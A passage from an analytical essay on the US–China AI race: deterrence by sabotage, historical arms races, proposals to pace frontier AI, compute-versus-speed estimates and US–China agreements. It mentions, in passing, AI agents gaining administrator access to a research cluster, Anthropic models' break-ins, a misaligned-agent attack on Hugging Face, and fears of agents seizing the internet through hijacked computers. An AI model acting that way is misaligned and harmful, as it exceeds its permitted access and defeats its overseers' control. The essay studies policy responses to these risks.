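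*The Manhattan Trap* also too quickly dismisses one argument for racing. Chinese leaders might be unaware of superintelligence today but alert to it in three years, which would give the United States a reason to finish building it before then. Rendall and colleagues think this is partly true. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes a preventive war less likely. But to take advantage of this, the American government would have to stop announcing that whoever wins AI wins everything.

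Another reply is that a terrible shared danger doesn't necessarily make anyone cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a large prize for the winner makes rivals race however big the catastrophe is. If a country expects its rival to launch an equally risky system next month anyway, waiting gives up the prize without removing the danger, and making the disaster twice as bad makes both choices worse by the same amount. This is compatible with Katzke and Futerman's conclusion, since they too think countries will race unless each believes the other will hold back, but it means that frightening both governments is not enough to stop them.

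Katzke and Futerman say the United States can pursue a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. Their argument against racing applies much more to Aschenbrenner's plan than to cheap electricity, faster adoption of AI by hospitals or better chips.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they believe that rivals may soon be able to stop each other without a war. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and model it on nuclear deterrence. A country that saw a rival close to a dominant AI could sabotage the project, for instance with a cyberattack. Since every project would be vulnerable, no government would gain by trying to dominate the others. The three stress that they are describing a deterrent, not calling for attacks. Two of them had earlier warned about falling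 behind. Mateusz recalls that in 2021 Schmidt, a former head of Google, complained that China was not letting regulation slow it down, and that in 2023 Wang, an AI entrepreneur, wanted the United States to "move fastest".

If the three are right, a race for dominance is self-defeating, because others have more reason to sabotage it as it nears success. Events since 2025 have made the cyberattacks easier to imagine. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters without help from a foreign government.

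But deterrence works only if each side can see when the other is about to cross a line, and no one has defined the line. An attack on an ordinary data centre would look like unprovoked aggression, and an attack after the decisive breakthrough would come too late. A well-defended project might also survive cyberattacks, and then a rival could stop it only with missiles. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, and point out that American leaders risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

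China could also put pressure on Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, without attacking American soil. Ferguson describes how Beijing could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and dare Washington to object. He thinks China may be considering such a first move to prevent a disastrous American cyberattack on its weaker systems.

Doubts about whether sabotage would work help the accelerationist's case, because one of the dangers in *The Manhattan Trap* shrinks if China can't stop an American project. But the same doubts mean that the United States couldn't count on stopping a Chinese project either.

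### Three earlier races

The American atomic bomb project began as a race against Germany. The physicist Edward Teller worried in the summer of 1942 that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some stayed uneasy until the first test, in July 1945. Germany had surrendered by then and had never come close to building a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

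Einstein didn't know this, though, and neither did anyone in Washington. Germany had excellent physicists, and ignoring them in 1942 would have been a serious risk. It is harder to justify the risks the project kept taking after Germany's defeat was certain. Fear of a rival had created an organisation with its own momentum. The project also helped create a new rival, since Soviet spies inside it probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two.

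The missile gap began with a bluff in 1957, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Better intelligence in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Khrushchev had hoped to frighten the Americans into giving way, but he started a build-up that left his country further behind.

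The United States had a real rival in the space race. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, surprising American officials who had let their own programme fall behind schedule. The United States launched its own within four months. In the mid-1960s it spent more than 4% of the federal budget on its space agency, NASA, as both countries tried to reach the Moon. Both took risks with their crews. Three American astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in January 1967, and a Soviet cosmonaut died three months later when his parachute failed. After the fire, NASA flew no crews for 20 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft. It still landed astronauts on the Moon first, in July 1969.

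Three famous cases can't show how often a feared rival turns out to be real, but they suggest that governments can either overestimate or underestimate a rival. In 1957 the Americans overestimated Soviet missiles and underestimated Soviet satellites, so officials were not simply biased towards alarm. Governments now have better evidence about Chinese AI, because anyone can test a released model. A repeat of the missile gap is therefore more likely to involve what Chinese laboratories keep hidden or what Chinese leaders intend.

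### Talking a race into existence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. In a 2018 paper with Stephen Cave, he warned that such talk could discourage countries from working together on safety and help start the race it describes. He later wrote a chapter on the subject titled "The most dangerous fiction", which Rendall and colleagues cite.

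Talk of an AI race has intensified since then. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI for a decisive advantage. Mateusz warns that such a programme could provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to beat. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that losing in AI would mean "game over", and Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

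After two years of American talk about an AI race, the Chinese government still puts most of its emphasis on applications. The clearest reaction that Ferguson reports is an article by the head of China's Ministry of State Security, who called for research into the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for strategic assets. DeepSeek's founder has wanted AGI for years, but nothing suggests that he got the idea from American politicians. Talk of a race has not started one so far, though an actual American crash programme would be a much stronger test than speeches.

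Even in Washington, officials have only partly acted on their talk of a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, defines racing as letting the wish to reach AGI first drive a country's decisions on AI. A government that did this would avoid rules that slow its own developers and would try to slow its competitors. The Trump administration has consistently avoided such rules, but it has also reopened sales of advanced chips to China.

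Racing's effect on American rules is easier to document than its effect on China. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that conflict with the "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance", and not to create any new body to regulate AI. In May, Trump was due to sign an order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to submit advanced models for federal review before release. He postponed it at the last moment, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit models 30 days before release.

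Rivalry with China may have been more an excuse than the cause. Politico attributed the delay to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and an administration that dislikes regulation might have weakened the order even if China had no AI industry. But the argument about China also persuades people who don't share that dislike. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, raised more than $125 million in a year while warning that AI rules would help China gain superiority.

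### Tests and promises under pressure

American AI companies' most important rivals are usually other American companies. In April 2025, people who had tested OpenAI's models told the Financial Times that they now had days for safety checks that had once taken months, and blamed the pressure to release quickly. The same month, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that included announcing the change publicly.

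Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when it dropped a unilateral commitment, in place since 2023, to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Models of racing predict this reasoning from a firm that doesn't trust its rivals to stop. The argument may be correct for Anthropic, but each of its competitors can also use it.

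The episode is good evidence that competition weakens companies' promises, but weaker evidence about how they act, because Anthropic did pause some of its training by early September, after OpenAI had publicly stopped part of its own. OpenAI's example may not have been decisive, since the break-ins by Anthropic's models gave Anthropic separate reasons to pause.

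## Whether the United States could slow down and keep its lead

By early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their training. Neither could keep slowing down for long while its competitors carried on. Accelerationists think the United States is in the same position with China, and that any slowdown at home would give China the lead. Whether they are right depends largely on how fast Chinese developers could advance without American chips and models to build on.

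### Amodei's proposal

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei shares many of the accelerationists' hopes. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that since about the summer, AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors, and this development could outrun people's ability to control them. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those in the attack but more capable could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

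He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR's, the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Some bank supervisors already work this way.
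2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements could be illegal without the government's help.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to stop the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

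Employees of frontier AI companies called for pacing before their bosses did. In July, more than 1,300 of them asked the US government to prepare for it through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Sam Altman and Elon Musk later responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that Altman wanted both American regulation and an agreement with Beijing, and that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google.

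### Two weeks in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

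Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic is starting with 14. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait delays research by a little over two days, and a 90-day wait delays it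 by 15. Amodei accurately calls the wait a "first small step". Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors do not seem to have expected the plan to cost much, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

Other proposals go much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that companies should use for AI research only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They also consider requiring companies to use 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety work that they publish.

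### Turning compute into research speed

In an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack assumes that slowing down makes AI safer and asks only whether the United States could do so and keep its lead. He concludes that it could, because he thinks the real American advantage is a lead of several years in compute rather than a lead of a few months in research.

A leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, but Parrack estimates that, with equally capable AI, its research would be only about 1.9 times as fast. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and extra chips do little to shorten that wait. The estimated speed advantage is close to the square root of the compute advantage. If that relation holds generally, a company that gives up half of its research compute loses only about 29% of its speed.

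| Share of its research compute the American company keeps | Compute relative to the Chinese company's | Research speed relative to the Chinese company's |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 57% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 29% | 1 | 1 |
| 14% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

An American company could therefore move 43% of its research compute to safety and security and still do research 1.4 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. It would lose its speed advantage only if it moved more than 71%.

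At least one serious proposal would go slightly past that point. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping research on AI capabilities at 15% of a company's compute, which they estimate would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research before the cap. Cutting that to 15% leaves 23% of the original research compute, so the American company would do research about 0.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart that carried on as before.

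Parrack also argues that the compute America doesn't spend on research could run far more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. Even if three American companies each spent half a unit, the ratio would be 15 to one. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the overall American advantage at about seven to one, which would lower the first ratio from 17 to 13.

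### How much delay a seven-month lead allows

Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and most tests in 2026 found a similar or shorter lag. If American companies did research 1.9 times as fast, the lag should have grown by more than five months every year. It may not have grown partly because AI has only recently begun to speed up research much. But Chinese developers also learn from American models.

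This makes their pace during an American slowdown the crucial unknown, as tilmanr and Schaeffer argue. Let *L* be the American lead in months, *T* the length of the slowdown, and *c* China's pace as a share of full American speed. The United States stays ahead as long as the total delay is less than

L + (1 − c) × T.

With a lead of seven months, the largest affordable delay is as follows.

| China's pace (full American speed = 100%) | Over one year | Over two years |
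|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 10 months | 13 months |
| 53% (Parrack's 1.9, reversed) | The whole year | 18 months |

If China keeps advancing at full American speed, the United States can't take the extra year or two that Amodei wants and keep its lead. It can take one year if China's pace falls to three quarters of that speed. Lifland and colleagues expect an American slowdown to cause some of that fall by itself, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. Those companies can still learn from models that American companies have already released, though, so the effect would take time to appear.

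The result therefore depends on export controls and security. Access to chips affects *c*, because a Chinese company with more compute depends less on American discoveries. Theft affects *L*, because a spy who copied the best American model could erase the seven-month lead overnight. Parrack argues that pacing would help here, since laboratories need time to protect themselves against a foreign government, but it would help only if they used the time for that purpose.

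One of three objections Parrack takes up is that China might pool its compute while American companies compete with each other. If China's leading company has a quarter of the country's AI compute, a national project would have four times as much as that company and slightly more than the leading American laboratory. American companies could respond by working together, but they would need much the same legal permission as for Amodei's second step.

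Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States slows down. If the leading American company's compute advantage over its rival fell from 3.5 times to 1.7 times, its research would be only 1.3 times as fast as the rival's, and it would need 59% of its compute to keep up. A slowdown that would preserve the lead under strict controls could then lose it.

The United States might also lose its lead by accident, since outsiders can test only the models that Chinese companies release. A company that has moved chips from research to customers can move them back, but this would restore only its speed, not the time it had lost. A careful government would therefore leave a margin for what Chinese laboratories might be hiding and not plan on using the whole 13 or 18 months.

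### What safety rules cost

Most safety rules would reduce the American lead far less than pacing would. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten looked at bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They mainly require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass deaths, and protect whistleblowers. He estimated that testing would cost about $25 million, or roughly a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1% of the training cost. Alexander added another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and tracking chips' locations, so a tenfold American advantage in compute would shrink to about 9.8 times.

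Alexander considers a tenfold advantage in compute worth a lead of one to two years. On the same scale, a 2% increase in the cost of training would set American companies back three to six days. Selling chips to China matters far more, and he cites projections for how much AI compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and less than twice as much if the United States also allowed large exports. He points out that David Sacks opposed safety rules because of China but supported selling chips to it.

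Accelerationists would have a point if there were enough rules. By the same calculation, ten rules that each added 10% to the cost of training would double it, and the United States would lose about four to seven months, which could be its whole lead in models. Alexander accepts that rules on this scale might decide a close race. He also thinks rules on how businesses use AI could do more harm than their direct cost suggests, such as a Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and other institutions to check every year whether their AI discriminates.

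Alexander's 2% estimate doesn't settle whether the United States could slow down and keep its lead, because it covers rules such as disclosure requirements, which aren't meant to slow research as a speed limit would. Some rules could also protect the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they guard their models against theft, and tracking AI chips would make them harder to smuggle.

### The accelerationists answer

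Donald Trump responded to Amodei's essay by posting that whoever wins AI wins, according to Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Days after the essay, Jensen Huang called for going as fast as possible (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*).

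Johnson is right that a long halt would give up the American lead. If China kept going at full speed, a seven-month lead would be gone in seven months. But Amodei proposed a slower pace, not a moratorium. The companies that Johnson trusts to regulate themselves were also asking the government for help.

More worryingly, a country that loses the lead may never get it back. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, argues that the United States could always have matched a Soviet missile buildup by building more missiles, but that AI is different. He quotes Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril, who warns that the leader's AI could keep improving too fast for anyone behind to catch up. If Brose is right, misjudging the size of the lead could be disastrous, and the United States should keep a large part of its lead in reserve. But the same logic currently favours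 the United States, which has better models and far more compute to improve them.

Sacks, now the chairman of Trump's science council, told Amodei to stop if he wanted to, without asking for a cartel or a new regulatory approval system. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies already face huge lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers want reliable models anyway. This explains well why OpenAI and Anthropic might become more careful by themselves, but less well why they would stay careful if a less careful competitor started taking their customers. Anthropic's 14 days are a start on what Sacks demanded, but such a short period suggests that a company will do little alone.

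Incumbents could gain from a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who wants strong regulation, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. Leavy adds that inspections and recalls suit companies that keep control of their models, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. He says people downloaded China's Qwen three billion times in six months, and fears that pacing would leave the open-weight market to China. A government could reduce both problems by exempting models well behind the frontier, but an American company that wanted to release the weights of the best model would still lose out.

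Rules also tend to outlast the reasons for them. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land because of the noise, and no president ordered an end to the ban until 2025. The rule limited speed, so even a quiet supersonic aircraft was illegal. A cap on compute could have the same fault if researchers found a safe way to use more of it. Lifland and colleagues propose eventually limiting estimated risk rather than compute, but they admit that such estimates are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse them. Giving the cap an expiry date would be a simpler protection.

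Accelerationists expect cheating in a slowdown. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job on their chips and let an independent auditor check the published totals. They concede that research on capabilities is hard to separate from other work. An American regulator could demand the logs, question staff and fine a company that lied, but it would have none of these powers over a laboratory in Hangzhou.

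### Beijing's response

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Stan notes that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead by restricting China's access to chips. Another Chinese analyst, Ma Jihua, predicted no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it kept going.

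Xiang points out that the plan's export controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone but give China less reason to join in. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to encourage a mutual deal. Anthropic expects a well-defended lead in compute to make safety talks more likely to succeed. Both could be right if the United States used its lead to bring China into negotiations and then offered terms that did not make the lead permanent. Amodei's request to stop selling chips would put pressure on China but does not include such terms.

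### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and Chinese governments started talking about AI safety in 2026. During Xi's state visit to the United States in September, he and Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed superintelligence, without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

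| What they agreed | What the other side could check |
|---|---|
| A channel for AI safety incidents | Whether anyone uses it, but not whether each side reports everything |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Nothing until the governments say what the guardrails are |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Very little from outside |

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither the United States nor China has explained how their understanding on military AI will work. A satellite photograph can show a missile launcher, but not whether an officer or a program chose the target. The channel for reporting incidents is somewhat easier to test. If a Chinese agent broke into American companies' systems, investigators might trace the attack and find out whether Beijing had reported it.

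None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders spoke warmly but did not settle their dispute over chip export controls.

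The talks show that China is willing to discuss AI safety, but they reveal much less about whether it would slow down. Xi gives up little by talking, and the country that is behind has the most to gain from rules that restrain the leader. However, the United States has not publicly offered China a mutual slowdown to accept or refuse. Audited figures for the compute in Chinese laboratories would be much better evidence of reciprocity than another joint statement. IFP recommends using the dialogue to develop verification methods before the two countries need them.

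### Whether Americans would accept slower progress

In an AP-NORC poll from early October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and only 8% said it was too slow. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) adds that majorities of every party, age group and gender thought AI was developing too fast. Few politicians who promise to go as fast as possible can be representing what their voters want.

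The answers don't show what people would give up for a slower pace. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still want to stay ahead of China, and a question about a Chinese lead might get a different result. Wang thinks Americans must settle their fears about AI if they want to pull further ahead.

Many people worry about AI because it could take their jobs and because data centres use so much electricity, and voters may have these concerns in mind rather than frontier development. Slowing frontier development would do little about either concern, since companies would go on deploying the models they have and might move chips from research to serving customers. A government could slow frontier development, as most voters seem to want, and still disappoint many of them.
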